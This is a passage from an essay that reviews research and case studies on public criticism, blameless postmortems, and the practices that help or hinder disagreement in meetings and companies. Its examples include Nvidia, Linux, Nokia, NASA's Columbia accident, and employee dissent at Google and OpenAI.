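In most of these experiments, the rude person insulted a university, a country or a stranger, and said nothing about the task the researchers later measured. The experiments are therefore better evidence about public shaming, which demeans people, than about public criticism of people's work.

Older research on feedback fills part of this gap. Robert Baron (1988), in *Negative Effects of Destructive Criticism*, gave students either considerate, specific criticism of work they had just done or harsh, vague criticism that blamed them personally. Students who received the harsh version were angrier and said that in future disagreements they would be more likely to avoid or resist the critic and less likely to work things out together. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 effects from studies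 of feedback of all kinds. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance got worse in more than a third of cases. Feedback tended to work less well when it drew people's attention away from the task and towards themselves.

Huang's defenders could accept all of this and still say that criticism of a chip design should be public. None of the rudeness experiments tested this by giving people the same criticism either in private or in front of colleagues, and this is the main gap in the evidence on Huang's method. The nearest comparison is a small classroom study by Daniel O'Leary and colleagues (1970), who observed two disruptive children in each of five classes. Most of the children behaved better when teachers switched from reprimands the whole class could hear to quiet ones only the child could hear, and disruption rose again when the teachers went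 back to loud reprimands. But a child who misbehaves may enjoy the attention, which an engineer with a faulty design probably doesn't. The study also didn't measure whether classmates learned from the loud reprimands, and Huang's main argument for public criticism is that others learn from it.

There is little evidence that harsh criticism teaches better than polite criticism. Fonseca and colleagues (2013) compared ways of reacting to people who break everyday social norms and found that polite disapproval was the most likely to stop them from doing it again.

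### Code review

Software engineers criticise one another's work every day in code review, where a colleague has to approve a change before it becomes part of the product and other people can usually read the comments. The effects of this practice are hard to judge. In interviews for *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022), six developers said that conflict had led to worse code and five said it had led to better code; two of them said both. Four had lost trust in the review process.

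In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Carolyn Egelman and colleagues at Google studied pushback, which they defined as a developer's sense of unnecessary interpersonal conflict while a reviewer was blocking a change. They surveyed 1,317 developers and compared the answers with company records of how many rounds each review took and how much time the reviewers and the author spent on it. Pushback was fairly rare but had bad consequences. Long reviews were a useful warning sign, and the records identified most cases of pushback, but they also flagged many reviews that nobody had minded.

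A follow-up led by Emerson Murphy-Hill (2022) used similar records to see who faced more pushback. The odds of facing it were 21% higher for women than for men, and 54% higher for Black engineers than for white ones. The colleagues who review an engineer's code each day may not treat everyone alike, so this kind of inequality could arise even under a leader like Huang, who says he criticises everyone.

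*Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena et al., 2022) surveyed 93 software practitioners. In the previous year, more than half had received negative comments too vague to act on, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate ones. When asked to imagine a destructive review, women were less motivated than men to keep working with the reviewer. The survey was small and this last finding concerns imagined reactions, but it suggests that harsh reviews could drive some people away from a project without anyone noticing.

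*Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports a survey of people who write research software. One respondent said that review comments "can be rather dry" and seem negative even when the reviewer doesn't intend it. An engineer's trust in the reviewer might affect whether she takes a three-word comment as correction or contempt.

### Linux and Linus Torvalds

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, review code on public mailing lists. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into it, was famous for his abuse. In December 2012 he told a senior maintainer to "shut the f**k up" over a change that had broken other people's programs. In the same email he wrote, in capital letters, that kernel changes must never break users' programs. Programmers still quote that rule, so in one sense the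 public rebuke taught its lesson very well.

The harm done by public criticism is harder to see, because people who leave a project or never join it don't usually announce why. Sage Sharp, who had written the Linux kernel's support for USB 3.0, objected to Linus Torvalds's style on the mailing list in 2013. Two years later, Sharp explained publicly that they had stopped working on the kernel because developers there could get technical respect but not personal respect.

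Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, examined 1,545 emails about changes that Linux kernel maintainers had rejected. Of the emails that went beyond purely technical discussion, about two-thirds were uncivil, most often showing frustration, name-calling or impatience. That figure doesn't apply to all kernel emails, because it excludes purely technical ones and people may be ruder about rejected changes than accepted ones. The study also found civil emails that made the same kinds of argument, so the maintainers could have rejected bad code without the insults.

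On 16 September 2018 Torvalds apologised to the people he had hurt and "possibly drove away from kernel development entirely". He called his attacks in emails unprofessional and took several weeks off to get help with understanding other people's feelings. The project replaced its "Code of Conflict", which had warned contributors to expect criticism, with a code of conduct. Some developers predicted that code quality would suffer. Torvalds returned in October, and the project has kept releasing a new version every nine or ten weeks.

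He didn't stop criticising work in public. In August 2025 he rejected a late submission as "garbage" and said that part of it made the world worse, which was very harsh but described the code. In November 2024 the project barred another prominent developer from one release cycle after he abused a colleague on the mailing list. We can't tell from this history how the change in rules affected the number of contributors or bugs, because many other things changed too. But it is good evidence that a large engineering project can restrict personal abuse without giving up blunt public review.

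### How fear hid Nokia's problems

Nokia sold about 40% of the world's mobile phones in 2007, the year Apple released the iPhone. Six years later, Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy attribute part of the collapse to fear inside the company between 2005 and 2010.

Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and they pressed middle managers to deliver new phones quickly without telling them how serious the threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of their superiors and colleagues. They could see that Nokia's operating system, Symbian, was falling behind Apple's, but many kept quiet or sent up optimistic reports. Top managers therefore overestimated what the company could do, set more unrealistic deadlines and spent too little on better software.

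Vuori and Huy interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, which let them compare what middle managers remembered withholding with what top managers remembered believing. Interviewees described senior managers who shouted at people "at the top of their lungs". One recalled a supervisor who told him to move the data points on a chart so that progress would look better. Another had urged a colleague to challenge a senior manager, but the colleague said he had a family and small children. Edmondson and Detert heard almost the same reason from the technician with children in college.

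People interviewed after a famous failure may remember having seen it coming, and former employees may prefer to blame their bosses' tempers rather than their own decisions. The interviews also can't separate the effect of shouting from that of threats to fire or demote people, or show how far Nokia would have fallen anyway with ageing software. At Nvidia, by contrast, Huang rarely fires people. He is also an engineer who can often tell when a promise is unrealistic, whereas Vuori and Huy thought Nokia's top managers lacked technical expertise. Even so, Nokia shows that a company's leaders can press staff hard and still not learn bad news that hundreds of them know.

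### Blameless postmortems

A company can spread the lessons of a mistake without humiliating anyone. John Allspaw, then an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, explained one way to do this in a 2012 essay, "Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture". Google's engineers described a similar practice in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Together, their method runs roughly like this:

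1. Before anything goes wrong, the team agrees which kinds of incident need a review. At Google these include any loss of data and any outage that users notice beyond a set limit.
2. After an incident, the people involved write down what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed at each point. The company promises not to punish them for this account.
3. They meet to go through the timeline. At Etsy, a trained facilitator who had no part in the incident leads the discussion, and asks how things happened instead of why somebody did them, because "why did you do that?" makes people defensive.
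4. They list everything that contributed to the failure and agree on repairs, each with a named person responsible.
5. Senior engineers check the draft, and the company shares the final version widely so that other teams can use it.

Suppose an AI company releases a model and then discovers that 40 of the 500 questions in a safety test were in its training data. A blaming review might read:

> Daniel saved the test questions in the wrong folder, and they ended up in the training data. Nobody bothered to check the score. We have spoken to Daniel, and everyone must be more careful in future.

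A blameless review of the same failure might read:

> On 3 March the test's designer saved the questions in the shared research folder, where the team keeps most of its files. The tool that collects training data copies this folder every night, but the folder's description doesn't mention that. The tool copied 40 questions before the designer moved the file. Our release checklist has no step for comparing test questions with training data, so nobody questioned the high score. By 20 March, the data team will stop the tool from copying test files, and the evaluation team will add an automatic comparison that blocks a release if it finds a match.

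The blaming version gives Daniel a reason to hide his next mistake and leaves the tool and the checklist unchanged, so a colleague could cause the same failure. The blameless version gives other teams problems to check for in their own systems. It still criticises the work in front of the whole company, but directs the criticism at the folder, the tool and the checklist.

Google has also had people explain their mistakes on stage. *Site Reliability Engineering* describes an engineer who told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down an important service for four minutes before he reversed it. The founders and thousands of colleagues applauded, and he received two small bonuses for his handling of the incident. Nvidia's managers also explained a failed product in front of a few hundred colleagues. That audience could have learned just as much about the engineering, but would have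 drawn different conclusions about what happens to people who admit mistakes.

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples and found that structured reviews of this general kind improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. They counted only reviews meant to teach and not to punish, so they couldn't compare blameless reviews with harsh ones. Most of the benefit may come from holding a careful review, whether or not it is blameless.

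### Accountability and just culture

One objection is that people become careless if nobody ever takes the blame. Managers may also worry that a review focused on faulty tools and missing checklists will hide an engineer who keeps making the same mistake or who knowingly took a risk. Careful colleagues may find that unfair.

Allspaw replied that engineers who take part aren't off the hook, because they have to explain to everyone exactly what they did and help to prevent it from happening again. He also borrowed from "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason developed for dangerous industries such as aviation. A just culture protects honest reports of mistakes but makes clear which behaviour is unacceptable. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who applied the idea to healthcare, distinguished three kinds of behaviour, each of which calls for a different response:

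| Behaviour | Example at the AI company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The designer saves the questions in a folder that she doesn't know the tool copies | Support her and fix the system |
| At-risk behaviour | An engineer skips the comparison with training data because everyone does so before a deadline | Coach him and remove the reasons for skipping it |
| Reckless behaviour | A manager knows that the questions leaked and publishes the score anyway | Discipline |

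Reason also used a substitution test. If other people with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, punishing this person won't prevent the next failure.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Under aviation rules, a pilot who files a report within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. A company could copy the deadline and the exceptions so that staff know in advance when they are protected.

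It is hard to decide who should draw the line between recklessness and an honest mistake. If the manager who set the deadline also decides whether skipping the check was reckless, he can shift the blame for his own decision onto the engineer. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written about just culture, argues that who draws the line matters more than exactly where it goes. A panel from outside the team, like the ones the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to hear dissent, would be fairer. The company could still review the failure without blame, as long as it keeps the two processes separate and doesn't use what people say in the review to punish them for honest mistakes.

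### What remains untested at Nvidia

Present evidence suggests that the target of criticism matters most. Insults to a person or group do damage even when they are unrelated to the task, and feedback tends to work less well when it makes people think about themselves. Nothing in this evidence suggests that Huang taught the company more by insulting the architects of the failed NV30 chip than by criticising the chip itself.

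Tone matters too, but it is harder to regulate. Harsh criticism produces anger and avoidance, but politely calling someone incompetent may hurt just as much, and written comments can sound colder than the writer intended. Specific criticism is more useful than merely polite criticism because the engineer learns what to change.

Researchers know much less about the effects of repeated criticism. The rudeness experiments used one or two remarks from a stranger, while Nvidia's executives hear Huang's criticism for years. They may get used to it, as he believes, or it may wear them down. Participants in the experiments also had no warning of the rudeness, whereas Nvidia's staff know its reputation before they apply, and those who hate being criticised in public may never join or may soon leave. Public criticism could therefore work for the people who stay at Nvidia but fail at a company that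 introduced it without warning.

Whether the person criticized can answer back probably also matters. Programmers can reply to each comment on their code changes, and the reviewer has to defend the comment in front of the same readers. Nokia's middle managers didn't feel able to contradict their superiors, and most of the medical students whom the surgeon had discouraged didn't point out his mistake. Huang invites his staff to challenge him, but he also controls their bonuses and shares, and no study has measured how often they do.

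Huang's central claim, that people learn more from hearing a colleague criticised than from reading a good account of what went wrong, is also untested, as is his belief that the method reduces office politics. Nvidia could test part of this with records it already has. Staff send "Top-5 Things" emails that mention problems as well as plans, and the company knows who attended each meeting. If people who had watched a harsh rebuke listed fewer problems over the next month than similar colleagues who hadn't, that would suggest the rebuke had discouraged them from raising problems. If they listed just as many and avoided the mistake they had heard about, Huang would have much better evidence for his method than Nvidia's low turnover.

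## Which meeting practices bring out disagreement

People can leave important facts out of a meeting even when nobody has intimidated them. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so a fact that only one person has noticed may never come up.

### Why meetings lose information

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus explained the problem with an example much like this one. Three engineers have to decide whether to delay a launch. There are seven reasons to delay and four to go ahead, all equally strong. All three know the four reasons to launch and one of the reasons to delay. Each also knows two reasons to delay that the others don't.

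| | Reasons to delay | Reasons to launch |
|---|---|---|
| What each engineer knows | 3 | 4 |
| What the three know together | 7 | 4 |

Each engineer arrives thinking the team should launch, but if they combined what they know, they would delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see the better option until people pool their facts.

Discussion may not reveal the strong case for delay. Suppose each of the three engineers has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, but a fact that all three know has a 66% chance, because the chance that all three omit it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. On average, 2.6 reasons to launch and 2.5 reasons to delay will come up, so the two sides will seem about even. Stasser and Titus thought people also prefer to mention facts that support the view they already hold,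 which would tilt the discussion further towards launching.

In one experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. When each member saw only two of A's good points, 18% did, although the researchers had warned the students that their colleagues might have different information. In all seven groups that still chose A, at least two members had favoured A from the start.

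Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a gap of two standard deviations. Groups that had to combine their members' unshared facts to identify the best option were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the discussion of unshared facts improved a group's choice of which professor had earned a teaching award.

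Hearing the missing facts doesn't always change people's minds. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that people who started with the wrong preference often kept it even after they had all the information, because they gave more weight to facts that supported it.

It may help if colleagues know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to work out which suspect was guilty. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member had different clues. These were laboratory tasks with little at stake, so they show how much information a meeting can lose even when nobody is afraid to speak.

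### What one ally can do

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, each participant had to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time, although people almost never made a mistake when they judged the lines alone.

When one actor gave the correct answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. An actor who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong helped too, so breaking the agreement mattered more than supporting the participant's own answer. When an actor who had been answering correctly joined the majority halfway through, errors rose again. Participants who wrote their answers privately made about two-thirds fewer errors than those who said them aloud.

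Judging the length of lines on a card is very different from questioning a safety test, and later American studies found less conformity than Asch did. But his finding suggests that the engineer who suspects leaked test questions could persuade one colleague, the evening before her launch meeting, to say "I'd like to see that checked too". She may then find it much easier to speak, and so may anyone else with doubts.

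### The Columbia meetings

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows how a meeting can shut out a widely shared concern. About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day.

The engineers who assessed the damage had no clear images of the wing. They relied on a computer model meant for debris of about three cubic inches, and this piece was roughly 400 times larger. They wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. On 21 January Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, emailed a manager: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

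Two other managers had already begun to ask the military about pictures. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, found out, she asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them, but she didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. The colleagues said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to *Decision-making during the flight*, a chapter reprinted by Spaceflight Now, a manager told the engineers that they would get pictures only if they had a "mandatory need". Most of them couldn't explain the phrase, and they couldn't prove the need without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed a printout to a colleague instead of sending it, because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

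On the morning of 24 January the engineers spent 40 minutes presenting their analysis to Don McCormack, the manager who would brief Ham's team. The room was so full that people lined the hallway. An hour later McCormack summarised the analysis for Ham's meeting in about three minutes, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?", meaning repairs after landing, he agreed. She then asked for questions, and nobody pressed for pictures. The official minutes left out the foam strike. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

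The board's account points to several things about the meetings that discouraged objections:

- **The conclusion came first.** Before McCormack spoke, another manager told the meeting that he had assured the crew there were "no concerns".
- **People had to be brief and keep to their own subject.** Engineers at another NASA centre, who had worried about the landing, later explained their silence by saying that people "need to stick to their expertise".
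- **The engineers had to prove danger.** Managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.
- **Rank affected who got a hearing.** Engineers told investigators that colleagues and managers might ridicule them for raising doubts. But a senior tile expert, Calvin Schomburg, had already told Ham in her office that there was no serious problem. He wasn't an expert on the panels at the front of the wing, where the foam had hit.

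Ham told reporters that she had never received a formal request for pictures and had accepted the engineers' analysis, according to Spaceflight Now. She had some justification on the second point, because the engineers had concluded that the damage didn't endanger the flight. Rocha accepted this conclusion in writing on 26 January, although he and his colleagues still wanted pictures, and that probably made it harder for him to press his doubts. According to a later NASA presentation, equivocal emails also added to the confusion.

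The board found a similar silence before the Challenger disaster in 1986. On a call the night before the launch, managers at the booster rocket manufacturer overruled their engineers, who had advised a delay. A NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. An open invitation at the end of a meeting may therefore get no response once senior people have made their view clear. In Columbia's case, the board thought a manager should have said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." An engineer can answer that by describing what she doesn't know. The board also praised the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where managers must critically examine a decision themselves if nobody else objects to it.

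After the accident, one company at the Kennedy Space Center gave its staff cards they could pull out to halt any operation that worried them. Erin Doyle, an engineer who worked there, said in a 2024 talk that some staff were still uneasy about raising concerns, because the pressure to stay on schedule and within budget hadn't eased.

### How good the evidence is

Managers can choose from many other practices, but some have much better evidence behind them than others.

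| Practice | Best evidence | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The leader speaks last | Experiments | How many options groups discussed |
| People write before they talk | Experiments | Errors, ideas and quality of decisions |
| Silent memo reading | Company testimony | Nothing that Amazon has published |
| An assigned devil's advocate | Experiments | Arguments people thought of, and quality of decisions |
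| Equal speaking turns | Correlations in laboratory groups | Scores on group tasks |
| Anonymous comments | Experiments | How many critical comments people made |
| One-to-one meetings | A field experiment | How safe people felt, not how often they objected |

### Leaders who speak last

When a leader waits to give her view, other people can disagree without having to contradict her. Jeff Bezos told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he speaks last in meetings for this reason, and that he likes the most junior person to go first. Andy Grove wanted senior people to hold back until the group had talked, for similar reasons.

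Experiments suggest that groups consider more options when leaders wait to give their opinions. Carrie Leana (1985) put students into 52 groups of four and found that groups discussed fewer solutions when their leaders pushed a solution of their own. Those leaders differed in more than when they spoke, but Lynn Anderson and William Balzer (1991) varied only the timing in a field experiment, and groups came up with more options when leaders gave their opinions later.

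A leader whose view is already known can't hide it by waiting to speak. Ham's colleagues had heard her call foam a maintenance problem, so they could have guessed her opinion even if she had said nothing. A leader in that position would probably do better to ask for arguments against her view.

### Writing before talking

People who write down their concerns before a meeting can do it without knowing what the others think or waiting for a gap in the conversation. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that people working alone produced more ideas than the same number of people in a discussion, mainly because only one person can talk at a time.

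Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) studied groups whose members had to pool what each of them knew to find the best option. These groups made worse decisions when members learned one another's preferences before the discussion, because they then paid less attention to the facts. So instead of starting by circulating everyone's vote, a manager could ask each person to write down an answer to "What do you know about this launch that the rest of us may not?"

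At Amazon, a team that wants a decision writes a memo of up to six pages, and everyone reads it in silence at the start of the meeting. Bezos banned slide presentations from senior meetings in 2004. He has said that executives asked to read the memo beforehand would pretend in the discussion that they had. The silence gives a junior engineer time to find a flaw before anyone senior has commented.

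Amazon's memos mostly increase the information that everyone in a meeting shares. The writers choose what to include and are usually the people who want the proposal approved, so facts they don't know or would rather omit may not come up. Amazon has published no comparison of decisions made with and without memos, so the case for them relies on the company's own claims.

The Columbia shuttle accident gives some support for writing in full sentences instead of using slides. The engineers' key slide had a reassuring title about test data, and mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was what they then estimated to be 640 times larger than the debris in the tests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. A memo could also bury the size difference, but a reader would be more likely to find it than someone listening to a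 three-minute summary.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A company can assign anyone in a meeting to be devil's advocate and argue against the favoured option. The role gives that person permission to object. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that pretending to disagree could replace real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a person who really disagreed with three versions of a devil's advocate. The real dissenter led the others to think of more ideas, and more original ones, than any of the three advocates did.

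One explanation is that listeners know an assigned critic will stop when the exercise ends, so they don't have to consider that she may be right. But Nemeth and colleagues measured the thoughts people had, not how well the group decided. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Members of the consensus groups, however, were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

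Pretended and real dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three that decided several times how to divide money between two alternatives. A devil's advocate reduced the tendency to keep backing a losing choice in groups whose members had disagreed at the outset. A manager who appoints one for a team that already agrees may therefore gain little.

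A more demanding version is to have everyone, rather than one critic, argue for their options. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups with a procedure for advocating options discussed more shared and more unshared facts than groups that talked freely. Nemeth describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, spends several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong (Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*). She considers this close to real dissent because the writers have to take the opposite case seriously, but she is describing the firm's practice, not testing it.

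The engineer with the suspicious score has real doubts, so her manager doesn't need to assign someone to play devil's advocate. He could ask her to spend five minutes explaining how the test might be wrong. Raising the objection would then be part of her job, and her colleagues would still hear it from someone who believes it.

### Equal speaking turns

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people in small groups tasks such as puzzles and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower. In their first study, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in groups' scores. The untraced claim that psychological safety explains 43% of team performance may come from this figure, since Duhigg's article about Google discussed both this research and psychological safety.

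Other researchers have disputed the findings. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking made no reliable difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the earlier data and doubted that groups have a general ability. Woolley and others replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills.

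None of this work shows that a manager can improve a team by asking each person to speak in turn. Woolley and colleagues observed how groups talked without assigning any of them to take equal turns. Good groups may share speaking time because their members are already comfortable and capable. Giving everyone a turn is easy and spares quiet people from having to interrupt, but people can still use their turns to repeat what everybody knows.

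### Anonymous questions and polls

Commenting anonymously removes the risk of becoming known as a troublemaker. Tom Postmes and Martin Lea (2000) pooled experiments on anonymous group discussions by computer. The only reliable effect they found was that people contributed more, especially more criticism. They didn't find that anonymous groups consistently made better decisions.

Anonymity also makes objections harder to follow up, because nobody is there to defend them or explain what prompted them. *conviction by proxy*, an essay by a consultant who promotes an anonymous method, concedes that an anonymous objection can sound much like a devil's advocate's. The NASA board found that dissent rarely reached senior managers even though the agency had an anonymous reporting system, so such a system isn't enough if nobody with authority acts on the reports.

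Polls may be most useful for showing people with doubts that others share them. Suppose that four of the 12 people at the launch meeting doubt the test score and each thinks she is the only one. An anonymous poll asking "Would you want this score rechecked before release?" would show all four that they are not alone, and Asch's results suggest that some would then speak. The manager has to run the poll before the discussion starts to favour one answer, and ask about the concern rather than the final decision.

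### Large meetings and private conversations

A large meeting brings more knowledge into the room but gives each person less chance to share it. If 30 people meet for an hour, each can speak for two minutes on average. In an experiment by Stasser, Laurie Taylor and Coral Hanna (1989), groups discussed 46% of the facts that everybody knew but only 18% of the facts that just one member knew. The gap was wider in groups of six than in groups of three.

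A junior employee may find it easier to raise a half-formed worry in private. Grove valued one-to-one meetings for this reason, and it is also why Nvidia's lack of regular ones has a drawback. If a company replaces private conversations with large meetings, senior staff may hear the arguments better, but junior staff may lose their easiest way to reach someone who can act. The Novartis trial found that encouraging one-to-ones made people feel slightly safer, but no published experiment seems to have compared how many warnings people raise in each format.

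Private conversations can also mislead a leader, as happened when Schomburg, who had access to Ham that Rocha lacked, reassured her in her office. This makes Huang's worry about private lobbying reasonable, but a company can keep one-to-ones and still let people check what the boss has heard. If someone privately tells a leader that a problem is minor, she can repeat the claim at the meeting, name its source, and ask the people who did the analysis whether they agree. If someone brings her a worry, she can ask permission to raise it without naming them.

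### Transcripts and chatbots

AI tools now record, transcribe and summarise many meetings, but it is hard to find an experiment that compares how often people object with and without one. The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that staff kept word-for-word records of its meetings. The Federal Reserve then decided to publish these records after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and concluded that the benefit outweighed the harm.

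A company's transcript usually stays private, so the effect may be weaker. But managers can search it and a court may demand it, so an engineer might hesitate to say "this could hurt someone" when an AI tool is transcribing the meeting. Transcripts also protect dissenters. A transcript would have preserved McCormack's remark about uncertainty, which the official minutes of the Columbia meeting left out, but an automatic summary that lists only decisions would omit it too.

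Chatbots can help people write objections, and The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026) gathers several studies on the subject. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time people took on professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Better writing may help someone who is unsure how to phrase a concern, but it does nothing for someone who fears the consequences of sending it.

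The same article reports that, in Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman's study of 1,100 people, readers doubted the sincerity of messages written with heavy use of AI. The messages came from supervisors, so the study doesn't show how a manager would react to an employee's warning. In a 2026 study by Shiqi Wang and colleagues, employees were more willing to take analytical concerns, but not emotional ones, to an algorithmic manager than to a human one, largely because they thought algorithms were less political. An algorithm might therefore collect more reports of suspicious test scores, but someone would still have to decide whether to delay a launch.

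None of the studies in the article tested whether people who draft objections with a chatbot send more of them, or whether managers act on those objections more often. The article's headline, that AI can silence employees, rests partly on a survey in which service workers who were more aware of AI spoke up less because they feared for their jobs. A survey of hotel employees found the opposite among those with supportive managers. If the engineer asks a chatbot for help, she should probably use it to check her reasoning and organize her evidence, but explain her concerns in her own words, since she will have to answer her manager's questions herself.

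## Whether safety in a team extends to challenging the company

Most research on psychological safety measures how safe people feel in their own team, but a team has little power to protect a member who criticises people above the team. In the trial at Novartis, weekly meetings with a manager made employees feel safer in their teams but no freer to speak their minds in the wider company. No published study seems to have followed engineers who argue freely about code to see whether they also contest what their employer sells, to whom, or how fast.

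The best available evidence comes from disputes at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Journalists hear about disputes that end in a resignation or dismissal more often than those an executive settles quietly, so these cases may make the companies look less tolerant than they are. They can also make the companies look more tolerant than they are, because objections that employees keep to themselves go unreported.

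### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. By then, Google had been telling other companies for nearly two years that psychological safety was the most important feature of its best teams.

Employees who learned of the contract first objected on internal forums and to executives. After the news site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, about 4,000 people signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. In April, Google held a debate between Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, and critics including Meredith Whittaker, a researcher who helped lead the opposition. Google repeated the debate so that it ran three times in one day and staff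 in other time zones could watch. About a dozen people resigned, and Bloomberg later reported that nine engineers had refused to build a security feature Google needed for sensitive military work.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, although Google would go on selling other services to the military.

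Maven is one of the clearest cases of employees changing a technology company's direction. They used internal routes before public ones, management argued with them openly, and nobody is known to have lost a job for signing the letter. But giving way cost Google little. Greene put the contract's value at $9 million, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $110 billion in 2017. Leaked emails suggested that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, so the company may have given up more than the contract. The concession also did not last. Alphabet dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and Google signed its Pentagon deal in 2026 even though more than 600 employees opposed it.

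Some organisers fared worse than the people who had only signed. Whittaker, who also helped lead a 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, said in 2019 that Google had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating, and she left that July. In November 2019 the company fired four employees, some of whom had campaigned against its work for the US border agency. Google said the four had searched for and shared confidential documents that had nothing to do with their jobs. A year later lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing at least one of them, which the company denied.

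### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, whose job included identifying problems with the technology. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including the biases models learn from their training text and the energy used in training. Google was putting these models into its search engine, so the paper's technical argument was also a challenge to the company's plans.

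Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what exactly they objected to, and said that without answers she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women in AI research and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and that her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said Google had fired her.

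Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that Timnit Gebru had submitted her paper for approval a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on reducing the harms it described. Her colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff that her departure had made some of them doubt their place at the company, and Google later changed its procedures for sensitive departures.

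In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her work email for evidence of how Gebru had been treated. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company. The researchers published their paper in March, and it became one of the best-known critiques of language models.

Gebru had written a paper on a subject Google had hired her to study and sent it for internal approval, the ordinary route for a researcher. Although an employer may reasonably accept an offer to resign, even one meant as a bargaining move, other researchers on her team could conclude that reviewers would judge their papers partly by how much they embarrassed the company.

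### Jan Leike and the people who left OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

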